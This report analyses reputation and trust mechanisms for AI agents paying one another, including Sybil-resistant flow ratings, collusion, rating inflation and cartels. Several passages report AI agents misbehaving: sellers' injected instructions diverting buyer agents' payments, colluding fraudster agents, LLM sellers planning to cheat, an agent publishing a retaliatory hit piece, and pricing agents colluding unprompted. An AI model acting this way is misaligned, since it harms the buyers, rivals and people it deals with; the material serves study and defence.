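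Suppose the data cleaner does 10 units of work for the map seller. It then creates three fake agents and reports that each did 10 units of work for the cleaner. If the map seller believes the reports, it may work for all three fakes. The cleaner can create a thousand more without doing further work.

Seuken and Parkes proved that this weakness is unavoidable in a system with the following properties:

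- Scores don't depend on names or on agents that have never traded.
- False reports never help the agent that makes them.
- Trust is strongly transitive, meaning that one trusted agent can win service for any number of others by recommending them.

The proof uses copying again. If the map seller would serve a hundred honest strangers on the cleaner's recommendation, it must also serve a hundred fakes with the same reported history. The system can't penalise the cleaner for its recommendations, because honest agents would then stop reporting who had helped them. The attacker can therefore receive unlimited work in return for a fixed amount.

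Seuken and Parkes limited the damage with a weaker form of transitive trust, in which each unit of work done on the cleaner's recommendation reduces the trust that its recommendations carry. The cleaner can no longer gain without limit, but they proved that some attack will still bring a small gain. They could remove that gain by also lowering the cleaner's own score whenever an agent it recommended receives work, but then an honest cleaner would do better by not reporting the agents that had helped it.

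Credit networks avoid the problem because an agent that vouches for another accepts a possible loss. If the cleaner vouches for its own fake identity and the fake doesn't pay, the cleaner owes the money. Seuken and Parkes point out that credit networks require agents to have some trust in one another before they trade, which strangers usually lack.

The impossibility result also depends on how one measures an attacker's gain. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proves that the result no longer holds under stricter definitions of that gain, and proposes a minimal set of requirements for resisting the worst attacks. This allows for more systems based on reports, but it doesn't make an effortless recommendation from a stranger any more reliable.

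### The links that fakes can't widen

Suppose the bicycle company and the map seller each trust the data cleaner with up to $10. The cleaner turns dishonest, creates four fake sellers and records that it trusts each of them with $1,000. Every path from an honest agent to a fake crosses one of the two $10 links, so at most $20 of honest trust can reach the fakes. This limit stays the same if the cleaner creates 10,000 more fakes or raises the links among them to $1 million. *AgentValve* explains its design using a small network with the same capacities.

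A cut is a set of links that separates one part of a network from another. The maximum flow between two agents equals the capacity of the smallest cut between them. The links that honest agents extend to an attacker form a cut that the attacker can't enlarge without their help, no matter how many identities or links it adds on its own side.

The limit is therefore useful only if honest agents are careful about whom they trust. Yu surveys defences that rely on social networks in *Distributed Computing Column 43*. In these networks, an attacker can invent many people but will struggle to get many real users to befriend them. Software agents may be less selective. If every agent extends $10 of trust to any seller after one good purchase, a fraudster can gain thousands of links by making thousands of small honest sales.

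A cut also limits each fake's rating separately, so all four fakes above could be rated $20, and buyers who treated each rating as a safe amount to spend could lose $80 in total. To limit the total loss, the system has to use up some of the links' capacity with each payment.

Ansley Post, Vijit Shah and Alan Mislove designed Bazaar in 2011 for online marketplaces. Before a sale, Bazaar checked whether the maximum flow between buyer and seller, based on past payments, was large enough to cover the price. It then reserved capacity along the paths it used, and permanently removed that capacity if the buyer reported fraud. Bazaar was designed to have a central marketplace operator as an intermediary.

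### Three ratings from payment records

Anduin, which Ramji and colleagues presented in November 2026, uses the cut argument to rank sellers that a buyer has never tried. It needs only the public record of x402 payments, not reviews or deposits. Each buyer has a link to every seller it has paid, and the link's weight is the amount it paid over a recent period, such as 90 days.

To rate a new seller for the bicycle company, Anduin follows paths of three links. They go from the company to a seller it already pays, then to another buyer of that seller, and finally to the new seller. In the paper's example, the company has paid a known seller $4. One other buyer has paid the known seller $8 and the new seller $8, and a second buyer has paid each of them $1. Anduin can combine these payments in three ways:

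- The flow rating is the maximum flow from the company to the new seller. All paths share the company's $4 link, so the rating is 4.
- The summed rating gives each of the other buyers its own copy of the $4 link. The first buyer adds 4 and the second adds 1, for a rating of 5.
- The amplified rating pools the two copies into a single link of $8 and lets the buyers use it unequally. The first buyer's payments are large enough to use nearly all of it, so the rating is 8.

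The flow rating is the hardest to inflate, but it often can't distinguish between good candidates, because sellers tie once they each have enough support to use all of a buyer's past spending. Ramji and colleagues found such ties for 78% of the buyers they tested, and designed the other two ratings to give more weight to sellers that several buyers had chosen.

All three ratings have the same basic protection. Suppose an attacker's fake buyers spend a total of m at sellers the company already uses. Every path from the company to the attacker's new seller passes through one of those payments, so they form a cut with capacity m. The new seller's rating can't exceed m, however many fakes there are. The fakes can pay the attacker's own seller millions of dollars, because the attacker gets the money back, but this doesn't increase the cut's capacity. The flow rating is also limited by the company's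 own past spending, so in the example it could never exceed 4, however much an attacker spent.

### The test on 813 buyers

Ramji and colleagues tested the ratings on 90 days of payments ending on 21 June 2026. They looked at the 813 buyers that tried a new seller in the following 30 days, and counted only sellers that at least two buyers had already paid. Each buyer had an average of 381 candidates, so a random guess would be right about 0.3% of the time. The team also calculated the least an attacker would need to spend, including fees of 1.7 cents per payment, to rank its own seller first on all 813 buyers' lists.

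| Rating | Actual next seller ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-25 place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of payments received | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Money received from buyers with a seller in common | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of buyers with a seller in common | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin, flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Anduin, summed | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Anduin, amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

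The third row is collaborative filtering, the method behind many shopping recommendations. It predicted buyers' choices slightly better than the amplified rating, but an attacker could reach first place for a twenty-third of the cost. Each fake needs only a tiny payment to a known seller to count as a buyer with similar tastes. The rating in the second row is even easier to manipulate, since one fake can make a tiny outside payment and then pay its owner's seller any amount. Counting payments makes first place expensive only because the busiest seller had received nearly 13 million of them.

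The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in total, but an attacker would probably not target them all. Relative to the money at risk, Anduin gives the weakest protection to the largest buyer, which had spent $12,612. Reaching the top of that buyer's list under the amplified rating would cost $291, or 2.3% of its spending. Doing the same for the 79 largest buyers together would cost 14.6% of their spending, and adding the other 734 would cost about three-quarters of what those 734 had spent.

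An attacker could also spread the cost over many sellers. Once its fakes have paid the company's known sellers, they can pay 25 of the attacker's sellers instead of one for little more than the extra fees. All 25 would get the same high rating. After a bad purchase from one, the company might avoid that seller but then buy from another with the same owner.

### What the payments leave out

Anduin's proof assumes that no honest buyer has yet paid the attacker. Small payments from other buyers to the new seller do little harm, because they raise the limit on its rating only by the amount paid. The assumption matters more if the company itself already buys from the attacker. Suppose the company has spent $4 on weather forecasts from a seller that the attacker secretly owns. Fake buyers can pay that seller, and the attacker gets the money back. Under the summed and amplified ratings, each fake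 can add up to $4 to the rating of the attacker's new seller for two fees, or 3.4 cents, so a hundred fakes could add $400 for $3.40. Under the flow rating, the hundred fakes could add no more than $4 in total. The rating that best predicts purchases is therefore much easier to manipulate for an attacker that already runs one honest business.

The cost estimates also count money spent at honest sellers as lost, though the attacker receives forecasts or other services in return. If the attacker can use or resell them, the attack costs less than the amount in the table.

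A more basic problem is that Anduin uses popularity as a sign of quality. A buyer that paid for a useless file raises the cleaner's rating as much as a satisfied customer would, because the payment record doesn't include complaints. Repeat business would be better evidence, but it is rare on x402. Ramji and colleagues also tried counting the different days on which a buyer paid a seller, which raised the share of correct first choices to 25.5%. This method would also force an attacker to wait, though the researchers couldn't put a dollar cost on the wait.

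The test has the same limitation, since it measures whether the rating predicted a buyer's next purchase, not whether the purchase went well. Some buyers also may not have been independent. Ling and colleagues found that most x402 payments on Base went between linked wallets or back to the payer. If one company runs many wallets on the same routine, their next payments are easy to predict.

Newcomers have no rating. A new buyer has no payments to start a path from, and a new seller stays invisible to a buyer until someone who shares another seller with that buyer tries it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start with a curated list of sellers, which brings back an intermediary for their first purchases. All four authors did the work at Circle, which issues USDC and has a commercial interest in showing that stablecoin payments can double as a reputation record, but anyone can check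 the proofs without trusting the company.

### Reserving trust for each payment

AgentValve (October 2026) adopts Bazaar's idea of reserving capacity but replaces the marketplace operator with a smart contract, which decides whether a payment may go ahead. Each link in its network shows how much one agent trusts another, with that amount split into an available part and a reserved part.

Suppose the company wants to pay a translator $5. It has no link to the translator, but it trusts the map seller, which trusts the translator. The company's software finds this route and submits it to the contract, which checks that both links have at least $5 available. The contract then sends the translator $5 and reserves $5 on each link, so no other payment can rely on the same trust. The company's feedback determines what happens next:

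- After positive feedback, the contract releases both reservations and adds a direct link of $5 from the company to the translator.
- After neutral feedback, or none before a deadline, it releases the reservations and adds nothing.
- After negative feedback, it permanently removes $5 from both links.

The translator can also give feedback, but its feedback can only reduce its own trust in the company. Nobody refunds the company if the translation is bad. The map seller loses some of its trust capacity but no money, so it is much safer than in a credit network, where it would have to cover the debt.

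*AgentValve* proves that honest agents' possible losses at any moment can't exceed the total capacity, available plus reserved, of the links from honest agents to dishonest ones. This limit covers all the attacker's identities together. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the amount at risk stayed constant, while under two simple rules based on total feedback it grew in proportion to the number of fakes. The tests do little more than confirm the proof, because the designers gave the fakes no new links from honest agents.

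A hostile buyer could try to destroy the network's capacity with false complaints. It might pay an accomplice through a chain of honest agents and then give negative feedback, which would remove trust from every link in the chain. But to reach the chain, it needs a link to an honest agent, which it can get only by paying one and giving positive feedback. Its complaint uses up that link too. If a path can have at most H links, each dollar that dishonest buyers pay to honest agents can destroy at most H − 1 dollars of trust between honest agents. With a limit of six links, a $10 purchase could destroy at most $50 of trust, or $40 by the paper's more careful count. The attacker's real cost may be below $10, since it keeps whatever it bought and might get a refund.

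An attacker can also tie up capacity without complaining. It pays an accomplice and stays silent until the deadline, which keeps the capacity reserved, and it can reserve the same capacity again as soon as the contract releases it. *AgentValve* leaves this problem for later work but suggests using shorter paths or routes that avoid busy links.

### Trusted roots and unnoticed fraud

AgentValve starts its network with TrustRoots, a set of agents assumed to be honest, which receive links to selected agents at launch. A new seller can buy more trust from a root by paying a nonrefundable fee. A $20 fee buys a $20 link, so creating fake sellers to exploit this starting trust costs as much as they could steal with it. Honest sellers pay the same fee, much like the dues that Friedman and Resnick's newcomers pay. The root doesn't need to approve each seller, but someone has to choose the roots and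 decide how much trust they may grant. If a root were dishonest, its links would no longer count as honest trust, and the guarantee would cover fewer agents.

The limit also rises as a seller earns good feedback. A cleaner that completes ten $4 jobs for the company gains a direct link of $40 and could then take a $40 payment without doing the work. AgentValve requires real trade before the cleaner can cheat this way, but doesn't make cheating unprofitable.

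Losses can also add up over time, because the guarantee limits only what honest agents could lose at one moment. If the company doesn't notice missing rows before the feedback deadline, the contract treats the payment as neutral and restores the trust behind it. The cleaner can then deliver more bad files the same way. A longer deadline would give the company more time to check but would keep trust reserved for longer.

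*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2016) describes a protocol that limits total losses for users who repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. In the worst case, the loss per user grows more slowly than the number of interactions per user and doesn't depend on the number of users. The motivating example is a game of exchanging favours in which players can barely tell whether anyone has done one, which is close to the company's problem with its files. The guarantee still permits some losses, and an agent that makes only a few large purchases may get little benefit from it.

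### Routes and fees

Limiting trust also blocks some honest payments. AgentValve's designers built a network of 1,055 agents from Ethereum transactions made between January and August 2026, and tried 100 payments of up to about $12. For 44% of them, the network didn't have enough trust between payer and payee by any route. With at most ten links per path and eight paths per payment, half went through. In an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six outgoing links each, nearly all payments succeeded with limits of eight links and two paths. The system would work much better in a busy market than in one that is just starting.

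Each payment also costs more than an ordinary transfer because the contract has to check the route and update its links. *AgentValve* reports that admitting a payment costs $0.04 to $0.21 on Ethereum when the payer has a direct link to the payee, about three times the cost of a standard token transfer. Admitting one along a single path of eight links costs roughly $0.11 to $0.56. Positive feedback adds another $0.015 to $0.075.

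A fee of 4 to 21 cents is 1% to 5% of the price of the company's $4 file, which might be reasonable for protection against a stranger. But the median x402 payment is one cent, so the fee would be 4 to 21 times the price of a typical purchase. A buyer could spread the fee over 100 forecasts by paying for them all at once, but would then risk a dollar instead of a cent. A cheaper blockchain would also lower the fee. Anduin adds no fee to each payment because it only reads existing records, so it suits one-cent purchases better, though it can't stop a buyer from paying a fraud.

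## Collusion, false reports and unfair exclusion

Limits on fake identities do little against agents that have different owners and agree to help each other. Suppose the data cleaner and the map seller each have six good reports and four bad ones from honest customers. Under the Beta formula, each scores 7/12, or 58%. Each then sends the other 25 payments of $4 and posts 25 good reports about the other. Each agent pays out $100 and receives $100, so it loses only the fees. On Base, where a payment and a feedback entry each cost about a quarter of a cent, the fees come to about 13 cents per agent. Both scores rise to 32/37, or 86%.

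Both agents would pass an identity check, and every report follows a real payment. Limits like AgentValve's cap how much honest customers can lose to the pair, but each agent can still pass the trust it has earned to the other. Mutual ratings don't prove collusion, because a map seller may need clean data and a data cleaner may need maps. Ignoring all ratings between agents that have rated each other would discard honest evidence from regular partners, and would miss a group of three in which A rates B, B rates C and C rates A.

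### Retaliation on eBay

Trading partners can also praise each other without any agreement, because each fears a bad rating in return. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) studied about 700,000 eBay sales from 2006 and 2007, when buyers and sellers rated each other and every rating appeared as soon as it was left. Each side rated about 70% of its trades. If they had decided independently, both would have left ratings in 49% of trades, but both did in 64%.

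The order of the ratings suggests why. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement between the two ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second but only 0.35 when the buyer did. When both sides reported a problem, the seller had rated second more than 85% of the time. When only the buyer reported a problem, the buyer had usually waited until the seller's positive rating was public.

Many unhappy buyers apparently did not report their dissatisfaction. In a sample from eBay's American site, 1.4% of buyers' ratings were neutral, negative or later withdrawn. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate by Chrysanthos Dellarocas and Charles Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21% of sales. But the habit of answering ratings in kind also had a benefit, since a seller's praise prompted buyers to report trades that had gone well.

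One remedy is to reveal both ratings at the same time, so neither side can react to the other's. RentACoder, a marketplace for programming work, switched to this system in 2005. The correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, but the average rating didn't change significantly, so there is little sign that many complaints had gone unreported under the old system. On MercadoLivre, eBay's Brazilian site, which also hid ratings at first, 18.7% of buyers' ratings reported a problem. That is far above the American figure, though Brazilian buyers may have had more bad trades.

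Another remedy is to let only buyers give ratings. In 2007, eBay kept its old system but added detailed ratings that only buyers could give and that sellers couldn't trace to a particular buyer. Bolton and colleagues, who advised eBay on the change, found in laboratory markets that altering the flow of feedback could make the feedback more accurate and increase trust and efficient trade. In 2008, eBay also stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. However, one-sided systems may collect fewer reports. Sellers on Amazon's German site, where only buyers gave ratings, said they received a rating for about 41% of sales.

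### Kind raters and paid ones

Ratings can lose their meaning even when nobody fears retaliation. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found that buyers' ratings of sellers became substantially more positive over time in five online marketplaces. An earlier version of the work, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), attributed at least 35–45% of the rise in one marketplace to raters applying lower standards.

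Filippas and colleagues say raters inflate scores because they don't want to harm the seller. Once most sellers have close to 100 points, a score of 90 looks like a warning, so a buyer that thinks the work was fairly good gives 100 instead. This raises the average and makes the next honest 90 look worse. When a marketplace introduced a new feedback system, raters were candid while their answers were private, but scores began to inflate once the answers became public.

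Debt records are harder to inflate, though a creditor could still mark a late debt as paid on time to keep a good customer.

Language models may be generous reviewers too. In one experiment in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025), 20 GPT-4o mini agents used RepuNet, the gossip system, while choosing whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme. About 90% of their gossip was positive, but about 85% of them were joining by the end, so much of the praise may have been deserved. The experiment also doesn't show that agents gave praise too much weight. Removing gossip lowered participation by only four percentage points, because agents relied mainly on their own encounters.

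Some sellers buy favorable reviews. *The Market for Fake Reviews*, a 2022 study of Amazon, followed sellers that recruited reviewers through large private groups on Facebook and other sites. They sold many kinds of product, including some that already had many reviews and high ratings. Average ratings rose significantly, but only for a short time. The study used a temporary change in Amazon's policy to measure how manipulated ratings affected sales, and found a large causal effect.

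Paid reviewers can be real people with separate accounts, so a method that looks for one owner behind many names could miss them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* reports that in the ERC-8004 registry on Ethereum, 81% of rated agents with a valid file and a listed service had feedback from reviewers flagged as fake identities, the highest share of any group there. That count would not include any reviewers these agents hired separately.

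### False claims and coordinated fraud among AI agents

A language model that chooses sellers has to decide which claims to believe. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market, built mainly at Microsoft, where buyers' agents ordered meals and hired contractors. Some businesses advertised invented awards or customer reviews, or warned of food poisoning at their rivals. Others included text disguised as instructions to the buyer's agent.

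Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, though the most forceful false instructions had some effect on Gemini. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, false instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B also paid more to businesses with invented awards and reviews. These models came out in 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The market had no rating system, so the test shows how sellers' claims about themselves affect a model's choices. A ring of reviewers with genuine purchases would be harder to detect.

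Coordination can make fraud much more effective. In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) placed ten agents instructed to defraud others among 100 ordinary agents on a simulated social network. Fraudsters running on DeepSeek-R1 defrauded 41% of the ordinary agents when they could share information privately, and 17% when they could not. They supported one another's posts in public and often approached the same victim.

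The fraudsters' success also depended heavily on which model the ordinary agents ran on. When the fraudsters ran on DeepSeek-V3, they defrauded 11% of ordinary agents running on Qwen-2.5-32B but only 1% of those running on DeepSeek-V3. Because the fraudsters were acting on instructions, the experiment measures how much coordination adds to fraud and doesn't show that agents would start colluding on their own.

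*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) found some evidence of dishonest planning without such orders. It probed the intentions of language-model sellers in a market that relied only on reputation. Every seller planned to cheat at the end, when it had no future business to lose. About 23% showed signs of planning to exploit differences in the value of trades, such as by being honest in small sales and cheating in large ones, and about 16% showed signs of planning to exploit the delay before a bad rating takes effect. These figures measure plans, which some sellers might not have carried out.

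Ren, Zheng and colleagues also tested two defences that a shared record could support. In the first, another model watched public behaviour and banned suspicious agents, which cut the share of victims from 15% to 3%. It caught about three-quarters of the fraudsters and banned no ordinary agents. In the second, ordinary agents warned one another about fraud, which cut the share to 2% when all of them took part. But no agent in the experiment tried to frame an innocent one. In a real market, colluders could post false warnings, as they did in Zhu and colleagues' gossip experiments, and get an honest rival banned.

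An agent can also build a misleading record through honest work. *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (CSO Online, February 2026) reported on an account called "Kai Gritun", which described itself as an autonomous AI agent. The account had reportedly submitted 103 pull requests (proposed changes to software projects), and it cited its accepted contributions when offering to work on another project. The security company Socket called this "reputation farming" and warned that it could prepare the way for attacks on important software, though the contributions themselves may have been good.

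### How a public record helps a cartel

Two agents that have agreed to praise each other can check the public record to see whether the other has kept its promise. Sellers can use the same record to police a price-fixing agreement. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that the main threat to a cartel is secret price cuts by its members, and a public payment ledger makes those cuts difficult to hide.

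Economists analyse this as a repeated game with public monitoring, in which all players see the same signal of what happened, though the signal may be wrong. Suppose breaking an agreement once gains a member g, and being in the agreement at the start of a round is worth V to it. The signal looks bad with probability q after a breach and p when everyone has complied. If a bad signal ends the agreement and leaves its members with nothing, they have a reason to comply when

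g ≤ δ(q − p)V,

where δ is the discount factor. A more accurate record makes the difference between q and p larger. It also raises V, because fewer false alarms end the agreement.

Suppose three data cleaners agree to keep prices high and each earns one unit of profit per round. A member that secretly offers discounts can win half of the others' business and gain about one more unit. Let δ be 0.9. If the cleaners see only their own sales, which also fall when trade is slow, p might be 0.2 and q might be 0.4. V is then 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 3.6. The right-hand side is about 0.64, which is less than the gain of 1, so the agreement breaks down. If a ledger reveals every price correctly, p is 0, q is 1 and V is 10. The right-hand side is then 9, so the agreement holds.

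The same condition applies to an honest debtor, where g is what the debtor keeps by defaulting and V is the value of its good reputation. The mathematics is the same whether the agents have agreed to pay their debts or to overcharge their customers. In 1994, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved that if public signals are informative enough about who deviated, very patient players can sustain almost any outcome that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others could impose. Customers aren't players in the cartel's game, so their losses don't weaken the agreement.

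In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to encourage competition. Prices rose by 15–20% within a year, and the economists Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard concluded that the published figures had probably helped the firms coordinate. Software may not need an explicit agreement to keep prices high. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents built on language models could reach prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude.

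A ledger could make collusion harder by publishing defaults immediately and prices later. If the three cleaners learned about discounts only after seven rounds, a cleaner that cut its price would earn two units in each of those rounds, worth about 10.4 today. Staying in the cartel is worth 10, so the agreement would fail. With a six-round delay, cutting the price would earn only about 9.4, and the cartel would survive. A delay is easier to arrange on a private ledger than on x402, where each payment's amount is public immediately. It doesn't help if sellers post their prices openly and charge everyone the same.

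### Threats and boycotts

A buyer can use a rating for blackmail if a bad report would lose the seller more than it costs to post. Suppose the cleaner has 20 good reports and no bad ones. After receiving a good file, a buyer demands its $4 back and threatens a bad report, which would lower the cleaner's score from 95% to 91%. Posting the report costs a fraction of a cent. If the cleaner expects the lower score to lose it more than $4 of business, it does better to refund the money, and its record stays perfect. Bolton and colleagues heard accounts of such blackmail from eBay sellers but judged that dishonest sellers were a much bigger problem than dishonest buyers. Dishonest buyers might be a bigger problem among agents, since one buyer's software could make the same demand of thousands of sellers.

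An AI agent has already tried to damage a person's reputation after a rejection. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the charting library matplotlib, declined code from an account that appeared to run on OpenClaw, software for autonomous agents. The account responded with a blog post accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes that probably no human told the agent to write the post, and that no central party could shut such agents down. On a registry that accepts ratings from anyone, an agent like this could attach its accusation to its target's record.

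Groups can do more damage than individuals. Suppose a new cleaner charges $3, and the established cleaners threaten to give a bad report to anyone that deals with it. The map seller earns $1 a day from the newcomer and $5 a day from customers that would believe the reports, so it drops the newcomer, even if it knows the newcomer's work is good. Stern judging, the rule that marks down anyone who helps a bad agent, would strengthen the boycott. Once the group had given the newcomer a bad reputation, even agents outside the group would lose standing by dealing with it.

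The group may be able to exclude the newcomer without posting anything false. A ledger records trades but not refusals, so the newcomer's empty record would look just like that of an agent nobody has noticed. In a credit network, the group could refuse to extend the newcomer credit. If the members of a mutual credit system set credit limits together, they could give a competitor a limit of zero and describe this as ordinary caution toward newcomers.

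Some exclusion is accidental. Buyers' agents in *Magentic Marketplace* chose the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. A careful seller that takes longer to reply could therefore get almost no work, and almost no chance to build a record, even if the ratings were fair.

### Remedies and who has to run them

Agents can reveal their ratings simultaneously without a trusted operator. Each first posts a short code computed from its rating and a random number, then reveals the rating and the number after the other has posted its code. A smart contract can reject a rating that doesn't match its code. Either side could still refuse to reveal its rating, so the contract needs a deadline after which it publishes any rating it has received. MercadoLivre waited 21 days, but agents that trade every few seconds would need a much shorter period, which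 might end before the buyer finds the faults in a file. Hiding the ratings also doesn't stop partners from agreeing to praise each other, or a regular partner from retaliating in the next trade.

In laboratory markets, letting traders settle disputes by withdrawing bad ratings led them to distort their feedback strategically and reduced both trust and trustworthiness (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets*, 2015). A trader can post an undeserved bad rating to have something to bargain with. ERC-8004 lets reviewers revoke their entries, so its users could bargain in the same way.

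When eBay started its feedback system in 1996, any member could rate any other, but by 2000 it accepted ratings only from the two sides of a sale. Requiring a sale wouldn't have stopped the cleaner and the map seller, which really did pay each other. The requirement works better combined with another eBay rule, which counts each trading partner only once in the feedback score. The map seller's 25 good reports would then count as one, raising the cleaner's score from 58% to only 62%. To reach 86%, the cleaner would need 25 accomplices. The drawback is that a customer who returns 25 times also counts only once, although those returns are good evidence of quality. Any reader can apply the counting rule to a public record, but it depends on someone having checked that the partners are really separate.

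Audits can test the work itself. An auditor could pose as an ordinary customer and send the cleaner ten files, each with known errors planted in it. If the cleaner botches 30% of its jobs, the chance that at least one of the ten comes back wrong is about 97%. The orders would cost $40, or four cents per buyer if 1,000 buyers shared the bill. But the cleaner mustn't recognise the auditor, which is difficult to ensure in a market where every agent has to show who owns it. The auditor could also take a bribe or favour the sellers that fund it, so buyers would need a way to check and replace it.

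An appeal is the most direct remedy for a false report, and it can be worth paying for even when the original trade was small. A false report about a $4 job might cost the cleaner $50 in later sales, which would justify paying a person a few dollars to look at the file. Somebody must then have the power to correct the record or make readers ignore the entry. eBay's old system removed a rating only if a court ordered it, the buyer hadn't paid, or both sides agreed.

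Reid and colleagues distinguish markets where several organisations accept common rules from open environments with no central authority. Members of a market with common rules can appoint a panel and agree to obey its decisions. On an open registry, an agent can reply to a false report, but each reader decides whether to believe the reply.

Price-fixing and many group boycotts are illegal in the United States and the European Union, so some victims could turn to courts or competition authorities. A public ledger would help investigators by making identical price rises on the same day easy to find. Investigators would still need to identify the agents' principals to fine them, and would probably need the principals' messages or the agents' instructions to prove a boycott.
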